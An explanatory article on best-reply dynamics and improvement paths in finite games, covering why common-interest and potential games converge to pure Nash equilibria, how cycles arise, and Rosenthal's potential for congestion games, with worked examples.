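# Best-reply dynamics and improvement paths in games: when they converge, when they cycle, and what common-interest games guarantee

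## What are best replies, improvement paths and equilibria?

Best-reply dynamics is a process in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's outcome depends on what all the players do. The players start from some combination of choices and revise them one at a time. On its turn, a player switches to whichever choice gives it the best outcome, assuming the others keep their current choices. It doesn't predict how they will react or consider their past behavior. The process stops if it reaches an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. In some games this always happens, but in others the players can cycle through the same few combinations forever.

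Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, call best-reply dynamics "arguably the most natural way of repeatedly playing a game". Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, list auctions, job scheduling and network formation among the settings where researchers have studied the process. Whether it stops depends on the payoffs and sometimes on who moves when. Stating this exactly requires a few terms, most of which can be illustrated with one small game.

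### Profiles and replies

A finite game has a finite number of players, a finite set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Such a combination, with one strategy for each player, is called a strategy profile. The number of profiles is the product of the players' numbers of strategies, so there are nine profiles for two players with three strategies each and 1,024 for ten players with two each. "Strategy" here means a pure strategy, which is a definite choice rather than a lottery over choices.

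In the example, one player chooses a row (A, B or C) and the other chooses a column (X, Y or Z).

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **B** | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| **C** | 0 | 7 | 9 |

This game needs only one number in each cell, rather than the usual one per player, because both players receive the same amount. That makes it a common-interest game, also called an identical-interest, common-payoff or team game.

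Suppose that player $i$ is using strategy $s_i$ while the others use the combination $s_{-i}$, and write $u_i$ for player $i$'s payoff. A strategy $t_i$ is a better reply if it pays player $i$ strictly more than the present one:

$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) > u_i(s_i, s_{-i}).$$

It is a best reply if none of player $i$'s strategies pays more against $s_{-i}$. Economists often write "best response" instead.

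The row player's best reply to a column is the row with the highest payoff in that column. Against X, the payoffs from A, B and C are 1, 6 and 0, so the best reply is B. Against Y they are 4, 5 and 7, and against Z they are 2, 3 and 9, so C is the best reply to both. The row player cannot choose the column, so it can get at most 6 while the other player stays at X, even though it might well prefer the 9 in the corner. The column player's best reply to a row is the column with the highest payoff in that row. The best reply to A is Y (4), to B it is X (6), and to C it is Z (9).

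A pure Nash equilibrium is a profile from which no player gains by switching alone, or equivalently, one in which every player is already using a best reply. The lists above contain exactly two pairs of strategies that are best replies to each other, B with X and C with Z. The pure equilibria are therefore (B,X), worth 6 to each player, and (C,Z), worth 9 to each.

The definition only rules out gains from one player switching alone, so (B,X) is an equilibrium even though both players would be better off at (C,Z). Getting there takes two switches, and either one alone lowers the payoff, to 0 if the row player moves to C or to 3 if the column player moves to Z. (C,Y) is not an equilibrium even though its payoff of 7 is higher than that of (B,X), because the column player can move to Z and get 9.

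When a player has several equally good best replies, we need a convention for whether switching between them counts as a move. If the entry at (B,Y) were 6 instead of 5, X and Y would both be best replies to B, and a column player at (B,X) could switch to Y without losing anything. The row player would then gain by moving to C. So a process that allowed such switches could leave (B,X), even though that profile would still be an equilibrium. The usual convention is to count a move only when the mover strictly gains. Milchtaich (2026) distinguishes the two conventions in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*. If moves between equally good best replies count, the process can stop only at strict equilibria, where any player who switched alone would be worse off. The example as printed has no ties within any row or column, so the choice of convention doesn't affect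 it.

### The graph of improving moves

A game can be drawn as a graph with a point for each profile. An arrow connects two profiles if they differ in only one player's strategy, and it points to the one that player prefers. Milchtaich calls this the improvement graph. Biggar and Shames (2025), who survey its uses across game theory in *Preference graphs*, call it the preference graph and list "response graph" and "better-response graph" as alternatives. With three players and two strategies each, the eight profiles are the corners of a cube and the arrows run along its edges.

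In the example, every profile has four neighbours, two in its row and two in its column, so there are eighteen neighbouring pairs. Since there are no ties, each pair has one arrow. The table lists the arrows by starting point, with best replies in italics.

| Profile | Payoff | Row player's better replies | Column player's better replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,X) | 1 | *B* | *Y*, Z |
| (A,Y) | 4 | B, *C* | none |
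| (A,Z) | 2 | B, *C* | *Y* |
| (B,X) | 6 | none | none |
| (B,Y) | 5 | *C* | *X* |
| (B,Z) | 3 | *C* | *X*, Y |
| (C,X) | 0 | A, *B* | Y, *Z* |
| (C,Y) | 7 | none | *Z* |
| (C,Z) | 9 | none | none |

The two equilibria are the profiles whose rows in the table are empty. In every finite game, an arrow out of a profile means that a player can gain by switching alone, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles with no arrow out. Graph theorists call such a point a sink.

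An improvement path is a sequence of profiles that follows the arrows, with one player at a time switching to a better reply. If every switch is to a best reply, it is a best-reply path. Best-reply paths use only the twelve italic arrows, so there are fewer of them, but they have the same stopping points because a player who has a better reply also has a best one.

A path that follows the arrows for as long as possible either stops or goes on forever. If it stops, its last profile has no arrow out and is an equilibrium. If it goes on forever in a finite game, it must eventually return to a profile it has already visited. In the example, a path of nine moves must repeat a profile, because it has ten positions and the game has only nine profiles. An improvement path that returns to an earlier profile is a cycle. (Milchtaich says "closed walk" and reserves "path" for sequences that visit no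 profile twice.)

The argument does not show which of the two will happen, or that an equilibrium exists. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. The graph has four points, and at each one the loser wants to turn their coin over, which makes the other player the loser. The arrows therefore form a ring. Every point has an arrow leading out, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium, and the game has an equilibrium only if the players may randomise. Biggar and Shames note that one can draw this ring from the rules without inventing payoff numbers, since it depends only on the direction of each preference.

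Players who return to an earlier profile don't necessarily repeat the moves that followed it. Several arrows may leave the same profile, and the players may take a different one on the second visit. Which one they take depends partly on the order of play, the rule that determines which player may revise next. Heinrich and colleagues work mainly with two such rules. Under the clockwork rule the players take turns in a fixed rotation, while under the random rule each turn goes to a player chosen at random with equal probability. In either case, a player who is already using a best reply keeps it. If best replies are unique and a profile recurs under the clockwork rule with the same player to move, the same sequence of profiles must follow.

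The order of moves can also determine where the process ends. From (A,X), the row player's best reply leads to (B,X), where play stops, while the column player's leads to (A,Y), from which play can still reach the 9. Reaching an equilibrium generally requires that every player who could gain eventually gets a turn. If the column player never moved, the row player would settle on the best row in some column, and play could stay at (C,Y) indefinitely even though it is not an equilibrium.

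### Cournot's proprietors

Best-reply dynamics are older than game theory. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician and economist Augustin Cournot imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who have no costs and sell in the same market, where the price falls as the total quantity rises. The owners take turns adjusting their quantities, each choosing the quantity that brings in the most revenue given the other's current quantity.

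Cournot left the law of demand general, but a simple case shows how the quantities move. Let the price be 12 minus the total quantity. The best reply to a rival who sells $q$ is then $(12-q)/2$. If the first proprietor begins at 6, the monopoly quantity, the second replies with 3. The first then cuts back to 4.5, the second goes up to 3.75, and the first comes down to 4.125. Both quantities approach 4, and each proprietor's adjustments are a quarter the size of its previous ones. Cournot drew the two best-reply curves and the staircase between them, and described the return to their crossing point as "a series of reactions, constantly declining in amplitude". He saw that this return depends on how the curves cross. If they crossed the other way round, the same steps would lead away from the equilibrium, but he argued that the law of demand rules this out.

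Cournot also saw that the equilibrium is not the best outcome for the two proprietors. In the numerical case they earn 16 each at the equilibrium and would earn 18 each if both held their sales to 3. But the best reply to a rival who sells 3 is to sell 4.5, which earns 20.25 until the rival responds. Cournot therefore thought an agreement to restrict output would last only under "a formal engagement". Unlike the choices in the matrix above, his quantities vary continuously, so the proprietors get closer and closer to the equilibrium without reaching it. In a finite game, a path that converges reaches the equilibrium after a finite number of steps.

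### Fictitious play

Economists still use the name Cournot adjustment for best-reply dynamics. The glossary entry *Best Reply Dynamic* (2005) treats the two names as synonyms and describes the process as an extreme form of fictitious play. The American mathematician George W. Brown proposed fictitious play in 1949 as a way to compute the solution of a game. Each player chooses a best reply to the opponent's whole record of past play, as if the opponent were drawing at random from its earlier choices. Best-reply dynamics is the special case in which players consider only the opponent's latest choice.

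Suppose that in the example the column player has chosen X ten times and now chooses Z. Under best-reply dynamics, the row player switches to C immediately. Under fictitious play, the row player compares what each action would have earned over all eleven rounds. B would have earned 63 and C only 9, so the row player keeps playing B. Each further Z adds 3 to B's total and 9 to C's, so the totals are level after ten Zs in all, and the row player switches to C after the eleventh.

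Players who best-reply to the whole record of past play can converge in a way that players who reply only to the last move cannot. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's procedure, fictitious play, finds the value of any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In Matching Pennies, which is such a game, the players keep switching between heads and tails under either process, but under fictitious play each player's record approaches half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium in randomised strategies.

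The two processes are nonetheless closer than they look, at least in Brown's original version of fictitious play. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that modern textbooks have both players update at the same moment, while Brown had them update in turn. Suppose a player switches strategies under Brown's rule. The old strategy did at least as well as the new one against the opponent's record a turn earlier, and the new one does at least as well against the record now. Only the opponent's latest choice has been added to the record, so the new strategy must do at least as well as the old one against that choice. In a game without ties it does strictly better, so it is a better reply to the opponent's current choice, though perhaps not the best one. Brown's players therefore move along improvement paths, with long waits between steps. If both players update at the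 same moment, either may be replying to a choice that the other is just giving up, and the argument fails.

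## Why can improvement paths not cycle when all players share one payoff?

In a common-interest game, an improvement path can never return to a profile it has left. To see why, write $u(s)$ for the payoff that every player receives at the profile $s$, and follow any improvement path $s^0, s^1, s^2$ and so on. At each step one player switches to a better reply, so that player's payoff goes up. But that player's payoff is everyone's payoff, so the shared payoff goes up too:

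$$u(s^0) < u(s^1) < u(s^2) < \cdots$$

Each profile has a single fixed payoff. The path cannot revisit a profile, because it would have to return to a payoff it has already exceeded, and no move on the path lowers the payoff. A finite game has finitely many profiles, so if players keep switching whenever someone can gain, they must end at a pure Nash equilibrium.

The argument holds for any number of players, moving in any order, whether they choose best replies or just better ones. The players don't need to know that their interests coincide, because any player who raises its own payoff raises everyone's. The argument does require them to move one at a time, because a better reply is sure to be better only if the others don't move. It also requires a finite number of profiles, since otherwise the payoff could rise forever in smaller and smaller steps.

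The same reasoning gives a crude limit on the length of a path. Each move raises the shared payoff, so the number of moves is at most one less than the number of distinct payoff values in the game. The three-by-three example has nine distinct values (0 to 7, and 9), so no improvement path in it has more than eight moves. The longest has six, starting at (C,X) with payoffs 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9. A path to the 9 cannot pass through the 6, because that profile is an equilibrium, where play stops. No path can include both the 3 and the 4, because it would have to go directly from one to the other, and both players would have to change strategy at once.

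In a wider class of games, an improvement path contains at most as many profiles as the game does (Yildiz, 2024, *Potential Games*). Counting distinct payoff values gives a lower limit when many profiles have the same payoff. For example, ten players with two strategies each have 1,024 profiles, but if their shared payoff is the number of tasks they complete out of twenty, they can make at most twenty improving moves. Turns on which a player keeps the same strategy don't count towards the limit.

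### Two paths from the same profile

The proof shows that the players will stop changing strategies, but it doesn't show which strategies they will end up with. The table shows every step of the two best-reply paths from (A,X) in the three-by-three example.

| First mover | Start | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column player | (A,X), pays 1 | column to Y, pays 4 | row to C, pays 7 | column to Z, pays 9 |
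| Row player | (A,X), pays 1 | row to B, pays 6 | none | none |

The payoff rises at every move in both cases. The row player's first move raises it more, from 1 to 6 rather than from 1 to 4, but play ends there.

The order matters because a best reply depends only on what the other player is doing. When the column player moves first, it replies to A, and its own starting strategy, X, has no influence on anything that follows. When the row player moves first, it replies to X, and A drops out instead. Karelas and colleagues represent two-player games in a way that makes this visible, with a point for each strategy and an arrow from each strategy to the best reply against it. In the example, one chain of arrows runs from A to Y to C to Z and back to C. The arrow from X leads to B, and the arrow from B leads back to X. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies whose arrows point at each other.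 (Karelas and colleagues count such a pair as a cycle of length two, although nobody is changing strategy there.)

They prove that in a common-interest game without ties, the payoff rises along every chain of best replies until the chain reaches an equilibrium, and that each strategy leads to exactly one equilibrium. Here B and X lead to (B,X), and the other four strategies lead to (C,Z). The outcome therefore depends on who moves first at the four profiles that combine strategies from both groups, which are (A,X), (C,X), (B,Y) and (B,Z). From the other five profiles, best replies lead to the same equilibrium whoever moves first.

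If players may choose any better reply, the first mover no longer determines where play stops. Suppose the column player again moves first from (A,X), to Y. The row player could now move to B, which pays 5, instead of C, which pays 7. The column player's only better reply is then X, which pays 6, and play stops at (B,X). The proof rules out only the return of a whole profile, so the column player can return to X here because the row player has changed from A to B.

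### Why the payoff has to be shared

Improvement paths can cycle even though every move benefits the player who makes it. Rebrova (2022), in *Potential functions and Nash equilibria*, tracks the payoffs through the cycle of best replies in Matching Pennies. The two players play for a penny, and player 1 wins if the coins match. The table starts with player 1 showing heads (H) and player 2 showing tails (T).

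| Move | Resulting profile | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (H,T) | −1 | +1 |
| Player 1 switches | (T,T) | +1 | −1 |
| Player 2 switches | (T,H) | −1 | +1 |
| Player 1 switches | (H,H) | +1 | −1 |
| Player 2 switches | (H,T) | −1 | +1 |

Each switch raises the mover's payoff from −1 to +1, the largest gain the game offers, and lowers the other player's payoff by the same amount. Over one lap, each player switches twice, gaining 2 each time, and loses 2 each time its opponent switches. Both players end where they began, and the cycle can repeat.

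The proof fails for Matching Pennies at the step from "the mover's payoff rises" to "the shared payoff rises". The players have different payoffs, and a rise in one can undo an earlier rise in the other. To rule out a cycle, we need a single quantity that rises whichever player moves.

We can see the same thing by adding up the movers' gains. Lakheshar and Rezagholi (2026), in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning*, call this sum the weight of a path. One lap of Matching Pennies has four gains of 2, so its weight is 8. In a common-interest game, each gain is a change in the same number, so the weight of a path is just the final payoff minus the starting payoff:

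$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[u(s^k)-u(s^{k-1})\right]=u(s^m)-u(s^0).$$

If the path returned to its starting profile, the right-hand side would be zero. But every term on the left is positive on an improvement path, so the sum is positive and the path cannot return.

Changing one player's payoffs is enough to break the cycle in Matching Pennies. If player 2 receives whatever player 1 receives, both want the coins to match. Player 1's first switch still takes play from (H,T) to (T,T) and gains 2. Player 2's next switch would now lower its payoff from +1 to −1, so it keeps its coin and play stops. This game is called Coordination. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The graph structure of two-player games*, call reversing the sign of one player's payoffs reflection, and it turns either game into the other. Only player 2's arrows differ between the two games, and their direction determines whether the four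 arrows form a ring or lead to two equilibria.

Biggar and Shames also use reflection to show that a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss cannot have the same arrows as Coordination. If it did, reversing the sign of one player's payoffs would produce a common-interest game whose arrows form a ring. The shared payoff would then have to rise at each of the four moves around the ring and still return to its starting value, which is impossible.

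*When do Best Response Dynamics Converge?* (Roth, 2017) proves convergence in games where players have different payoffs by finding a number, called a potential, that moves in the same direction at every improving switch. This number need not be a payoff that any player receives. In a common-interest game, the shared payoff is itself a potential.

### Ties

The proof also requires each move to strictly increase the shared payoff. If players may also switch between strategies with equal payoffs, the shared payoff still never falls, but it can stay the same, and the players can then cycle through equally good profiles indefinitely.

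They may even do so without ever reaching an equilibrium. Consider three players who each choose 0 or 1. Everyone receives 1 if player 2's choice differs from both of the others', and 0 otherwise. Writing the three choices in order, the profiles that give a payoff of 1 are 010 and 101. Suppose the players take turns in the rotation 1, 2, 3, and a player whose two strategies give the same payoff always switches.

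| Current profile | Player on turn | Switches to | Player who could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 100 | 2, by moving to 010 |
| 100 | 2 | 110 | 3, by moving to 101 |
| 110 | 3 | 111 | 1, by moving to 010 |
| 111 | 1 | 011 | 2, by moving to 101 |
| 011 | 2 | 001 | 3, by moving to 010 |
| 001 | 3 | 000 | 1, by moving to 101 |

Everyone receives 0 at all six profiles. Each switch is to a best reply, because the mover would get 0 from either strategy. None of the six profiles is an equilibrium, because the player who moves after the current mover could raise the payoff to 1 by switching. But the current mover's switch removes that opportunity before the next player's turn. After six turns the players are back at 000 with player 1 to move, so they can repeat the loop forever.

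This cannot happen if players move only for a strict gain. At 000, player 1 stays because it has nothing to gain. Player 2 then moves to 010, everyone receives 1, and play stops. Likewise, from each of the other five profiles, the player on turn stays and the next player moves to a profile where everyone receives 1. The game has only two payoff values, so no improvement path in it can have more than one move.

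Choosing the mover at random also makes play stop in this game, even if players still switch when they are indifferent. At each of the loop's six profiles, exactly one of the three players can gain by switching, and that player has a one-in-three chance of moving each turn. The players therefore eventually leave the loop with probability 1. They then stay at 010 or 101, because any single switch from either profile would lower everyone's payoff by 1. But random turns would not make play stop in every game with ties. If all profiles gave the same payoff, players who always switched when indifferent would never settle, even though every profile would be an equilibrium.

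Common-interest games also have no cycles that mix strict gains with ties. Milchtaich notes that one definition of a best-response cycle includes such cycles, since it requires only one move to be a strict gain and allows the rest to be switches between equally good best replies. After a strict gain raised the shared payoff, a later move would have to lower it before play could return to its starting profile, and no player makes a move that lowers its own payoff. So even players who switch when indifferent can raise the payoff only a finite number of times, and any moves after the last rise are between profiles with the same payoff.

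Moving only for a strict gain can keep players from reaching a higher payoff. In the version of the three-by-three game where (B,Y) gives 6, the strict rule keeps the players at (B,X). If the column player switched to Y, the payoff would stay the same, and the row player could then raise it to 7.

### From any start to an equilibrium

In a finite common-interest game, then, players who take turns and move only for strict gains make a finite number of moves. If everyone who could gain eventually gets a turn, they end at a pure Nash equilibrium. The final payoff is at least as high as the starting one, and strictly higher if anyone moved. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) uses this last fact in a proof about common-interest games. The proof follows an improvement path away from a profile where one player could gain, and concludes that the path must end at an equilibrium which that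 player strictly prefers to the starting profile.

The existence of an equilibrium has an even shorter proof. Since the game is finite, some profile gives the highest shared payoff, and no player can gain by leaving it. The argument about paths also shows that players can reach an equilibrium from any starting profile without searching for the highest payoff or agreeing on a plan.

Players may not reach the highest payoff, as the path from 1 to 6 shows. A higher starting payoff can also lead to a lower final one. Suppose the column player moves first and both players use best replies. Play that starts at (B,Y), where the payoff is 5, ends at 6, while play that starts at (C,X), where the payoff is 0, goes straight to 9. A high enough starting payoff does determine the outcome, however. Players who start at (C,Y), where the payoff is 7, can only finish at 9, because the payoff at the other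 equilibrium is 6, which is less than they already have.

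## In which other games does every improvement raise a common quantity?

A game whose players have different payoffs can still have a potential, a single function of the strategy profile that rises whenever any player gains by switching. *Potential Games*, a 1996 paper by Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, defined several kinds of potential, which differ in how closely changes in the function must match the players' gains.

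Suppose that player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$ while the others stay at $s_{-i}$. Write $\Delta u_i$ for the change in that player's payoff and $\Delta P$ for the change in a function $P$ of the profile:

$$\Delta u_i = u_i(t_i,s_{-i})-u_i(s_i,s_{-i}),\qquad \Delta P = P(t_i,s_{-i})-P(s_i,s_{-i}).$$

Each kind of potential has to meet its condition for every player and every possible switch.

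| Kind of potential | Condition |
|---|---|
| Exact | $\Delta u_i = \Delta P$ |
| Weighted | $\Delta u_i = w_i\,\Delta P$, where each player has a fixed weight $w_i > 0$ |
| Ordinal | $\Delta u_i > 0$ if and only if $\Delta P > 0$ |
| Generalized ordinal | if $\Delta u_i > 0$, then $\Delta P > 0$ |

Each condition implies the ones below it. The weights allow players to measure payoffs in different units. If we restate one player's payoffs in cents instead of dollars, an exact potential no longer matches that player's gains, but it is still a weighted potential with a weight of 100 for that player.

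An ordinal potential must change in the same direction as the payoff of the player who switches, but not necessarily by the same amount. If the player is indifferent, the potential must stay the same, because it can rise only when a switch brings a gain, and neither this switch nor its reverse does. A generalized ordinal potential may rise or fall when the player is indifferent, but it must still fall when the player loses, since switching back would be a gain. The two therefore differ only in how they treat ties, so in a game without ties every generalized ordinal potential is ordinal.

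### A common-interest game with the same moves

If a game has an ordinal potential $P$, changing the payoffs so that every player receives $P$ leaves the pure equilibria unchanged, as Lakheshar and Rezagholi note. A switch is a better reply in the new game exactly when it was one in the old game, so the two games also have the same best replies and improvement paths. The last section's results on where paths stop in common-interest games, and how long they can be, therefore also apply to the original game.

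But players in the original game may not end up better off than they started. Monderer and Shapley illustrate exact potentials with a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's, then the potential.

| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **Defect** | 1, 1 ($P=4$) | 9, 0 ($P=3$) |
| **Cooperate** | 0, 9 ($P=3$) | 6, 6 ($P=0$) |

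If both players are cooperating, the row player can gain 3 by defecting, which raises $P$ from 0 to 3. The column player then gains 1 by defecting, which raises $P$ from 3 to 4. Play stops there, with each player receiving 1 instead of 6. The potential tracks only what each player gains by switching, and in this game it is highest where the players' combined payoff is lowest and lowest where their combined payoff is highest.

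To see how these can come apart, subtract an exact potential from a player's payoff. The difference doesn't change when that player switches, so it can depend only on what the others do:

$$u_i(s)=P(s)+d_i(s_{-i}).$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player receives $P-3$ if the column player defects and $P+6$ if the column player cooperates. The second term matters a great deal to the row player, who can't control it, so it doesn't affect the row player's choice. If both players received only $P$, defecting would be good for both.

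The damage can grow with the number of players. In a version from Krzysztof Apt's lecture slides *Potential Games*, each player who cooperates gives up 1 and provides 2 to every other player. Switching to defection gains a player exactly 1, whatever the others do, so the number of defectors is an exact potential. If ten players all start by cooperating, each receives 18. After ten such switches everyone is defecting and receives 1, which is 17 less than at the start.

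### A test for exact potentials

We can check whether a game has an exact potential by adding up payoff changes around small loops. Each loop involves two players, with two strategies for each, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. One player switches strategy, the other switches, the first switches back, and the second switches back, which returns them to the starting profile. At each step, we count the change in the mover's own payoff. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if these changes sum to zero around every such loop.

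One direction is immediate, because with an exact potential the gains around a loop cancel, just as they do with a shared payoff.

For the other direction, we can use the gains to construct a potential. We set $P=0$ at a reference profile. To find $P$ at another profile, we let the players switch to their new strategies one at a time and add up the movers' gains. The total doesn't depend on the order, because exchanging two consecutive movers replaces two sides of a four-profile loop with the other two, and the gains around the loop sum to zero. If player $i$ then changes strategy again, we can put player $i$ last in the order, so that only the final gain in the total changes, by exactly the amount that player $i$ gains or loses. The construction also shows that an exact potential is unique up to a constant, since its value at one profile determines it everywhere.

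In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the gains around the loop from mutual cooperation are 3, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to zero. In Matching Pennies they add up to 8, so that game has no exact potential. A game with two players and ten strategies each has 2,025 such loops, but it is enough to check the 81 that pass through one chosen profile.

Because the test requires an exact equality, changing a single payoff can make a game fail it. Apt gives an example with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 3 and a lone cooperator 0. If the column player's payoff from mutual defection rises from 1 to 2, the gains around the loop become 1, 2, −1 and −1, which add up to 1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. It has no weighted potential either, because the row player's gain and loss already cancel, while the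 column player's gain of 2 and loss of 1 cannot cancel at any weight. But each player still prefers to defect whatever the other does, so the number of defectors remains an ordinal potential, which is enough to guarantee that improvement paths stop.

### When every improvement path is finite

A game has the finite improvement property if every improvement path in it is finite. Monderer and Shapley proved that a finite game has this property exactly when it has a generalized ordinal potential.

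If there is such a potential, improvement paths must be finite for the same reason as in common-interest games. Conversely, if every improvement path is finite, there is a potential. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) constructs one by letting $P(s)$ be the number of other profiles from which some improvement path leads to $s$. If a player gains by switching from $s$ to $t$, every profile that leads to $s$ also leads to $t$, because the path can continue with that switch. None of these profiles is $t$, since a path from $t$ to $s$ and back to $t$ would be a cycle. The profile $s$ also leads to $t$ but isn't counted in $P(s)$, so $P(t)$ is at least $P(s) + 1$.

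The construction works even in a game that has no ordinal potential. Apt gives an example with two strategies for each player:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **B** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

From (T,L), the row player gains by moving to B, the column player then gains by moving to R, and the row player gains again by moving back to T. Play stops at (T,R). These are the only improving moves in the game, so every improvement path is finite. Counting the profiles that lead to each profile gives a generalized ordinal potential, with values 0 at (T,L), 1 at (B,L), 2 at (B,R) and 3 at (T,R). The game has no ordinal potential, because an ordinal potential would have to rise with each of the three moves from (T,L) to (T,R), yet have the same value at both profiles, since the column player is indifferent between L and R when the row player chooses T.

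If indifferent players could switch, the column player could move from (T,R) back to (T,L), and play could cycle forever. Such a loop, in which no mover loses and at least one gains, is called a weak improvement cycle. Voorneveld and Norde (1996) proved in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* that a finite game has an ordinal potential exactly when it has no weak improvement cycles. For games with uncountably many strategies, they add a condition on how the profiles can be ordered.

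In a game without ties, every weak improvement cycle is an improvement cycle, so the finite improvement property (all improvement paths stop) guarantees an ordinal potential. Any finite game without ties that has this property therefore has the same improving moves as some common-interest game, even if the players' interests look quite different, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A generalized ordinal potential contains less information about the equilibria than a shared payoff does, because it need not rank them. In his 2026 paper, Milchtaich constructs another such potential, whose value at each profile is minus the length of the longest improvement path starting there. It is zero at every equilibrium and negative everywhere else, and it rises with every improvement because the longest path from the new profile is at least one step shorter. In the three-by-three common-interest example, the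 equilibria (B,X) and (C,Z) both have value zero, although their payoffs are 6 and 9.

Both constructions start from a complete map of the improving moves, so they don't make it easier to discover whether a game has cycles. Lakheshar and Rezagholi developed an algorithm that also starts from this map but works for games with cycles. It groups profiles that can reach each other through moves that raise the mover's payoff or leave it unchanged, and gives every profile in a group the same value. When an improving move leads from one group to another, the value rises by at least as much as the mover's gain. The algorithm finds an ordinal potential if the game has one. Otherwise, it still assigns values, but they stay constant along each cycle. In Matching Pennies, for example, all four profiles get the same value.

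They then simulated players who received these values instead of the original payoffs and gradually shifted towards strategies that earned more than their average. In 1,000 random two-player games with ten strategies each, play converged within 100,000 steps in 96.6% of the altered games and 8.6% of the originals. The originals had less time to converge, because each one's simulation ended no later than its altered version had converged. Players averaged 0.76 in the altered games and 0.79 in the originals, measured by the original payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

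### Potentials for best replies only

If players always choose best replies, a potential doesn't need to keep track of other improving moves. Voorneveld (2000), in *Best-response potential games*, introduced a potential for this case. Whatever the others are doing, the strategies that give a player the highest payoff must be the ones that give $P$ its highest value:

$$\arg\max_{t_i} u_i(t_i,s_{-i})=\arg\max_{t_i} P(t_i,s_{-i}).$$

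Every ordinal potential meets this condition, but a game whose improvement paths cycle can also have a best-response potential. One example is Matching Pennies with an extra option, E, for each player. E pays 2 whatever the other player does, and a player showing a coin receives −1 if the other chooses E.

| | H | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |
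| **E** | 2, −1 | 2, −1 | 2, 2 |

Players who accept any improvement can turn their coins over forever, as before, so the game has no generalized ordinal potential. But E is always the best reply, so the number of players choosing E is a best-response potential, and players who use best replies stop after at most two moves.

Conversely, the two-by-two game in the previous subsection has only finite improvement paths but no best-response potential. Such a potential would have to be equal at (T,L) and (T,R), because L and R are both best replies to T. But it would also have to rise along the three best-reply moves that lead from one to the other. Voorneveld showed that a finite game has a best-response potential exactly when it has no loop like this, meaning a closed path of best replies that contains a strict gain. *Ordinal Games* extends his result to players whose preferences cannot be expressed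 as payoff numbers.

Using a best-response potential as every player's payoff gives a common-interest game with the same best replies to pure strategies. *Best response equivalence* (2005) studies a stronger condition, that two games have the same best replies even when opponents randomise. It finds that a large class of games that are not potential games meet this condition with some common-interest game.

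### Congestion games

Finding a potential by mapping every improving move is impractical for large games, but in some games a formula for the potential follows from how the payoffs are determined. In 1973, more than twenty years before Monderer and Shapley's paper, Robert Rosenthal found such a formula for what economists now call congestion games. In these games, each strategy uses one or more resources from a shared set, such as the road segments in a network. The cost of using a resource, such as delay, depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total cost is the sum of the costs of the resources it uses.

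Let $d_r(k)$ be the delay on resource $r$ when it has $k$ users, and let $n_r(s)$ be its number of users at profile $s$. Rosenthal's potential is

$$\Phi(s)=\sum_r\sum_{k=1}^{n_r(s)}d_r(k).$$

If the users of each resource arrived one at a time and each wrote down the delay on arrival, $\Phi$ would be the sum of these numbers. The last number written down at a resource is the delay that all its users currently experience, and any of them could have been the last to arrive. So when a player leaves a resource, the sum loses $d_r(n_r)$, the delay that the player was experiencing there. When the player joins another resource, the sum gains the delay that the player will experience on it. Resources used both before and after the switch don't affect either quantity. The change in $\Phi$ therefore equals the change in the player's cost. Since players want lower costs, their improving moves lower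 $\Phi$, and $-\Phi$ is an exact potential.

Suppose three drivers each choose between two roads. The delay on the first road equals the number of drivers on it, and the delay on the second is always 2.5. The table shows how Rosenthal's sum and the drivers' combined delay depend on the number of drivers on the first road.

| Drivers on the first road | Rosenthal's sum | Combined delay |
|---|---|---|
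| 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 |
| 2 | 1 + 2 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5 |
| 1 | 1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 6 | 1 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 6 |
| 0 | 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 7.5 |

If all three drivers start on the first road, each has a delay of 3. A driver who switches saves 0.5, and Rosenthal's sum falls from 6 to 5.5. Play then stops, because the two remaining drivers each have a delay of 2 and the one who left would have a delay of 3 after returning. Combined delay would be lower with only one driver on the first road, but then either of the others could save 0.5 by joining, which would add 1 to the first driver's delay. Rosenthal's sum would fall by the 0.5 saved, because it doesn't count the delay added for the driver already there.

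The argument does not require delays to grow with the number of users. Apt also applies it to cost sharing, where users divide a resource's fixed cost equally. For example, two drivers going to the same depot might each choose between a road that costs 2 and one that costs 3. Rosenthal's sum is 2 + 1 = 3 if both take the cheaper road, 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 if both take the expensive one, and 2 + 3 = 5 if they split up. Sharing either road is an equilibrium. On the expensive road, each driver pays 1.5 and would pay 2 by switching alone to the cheaper one.

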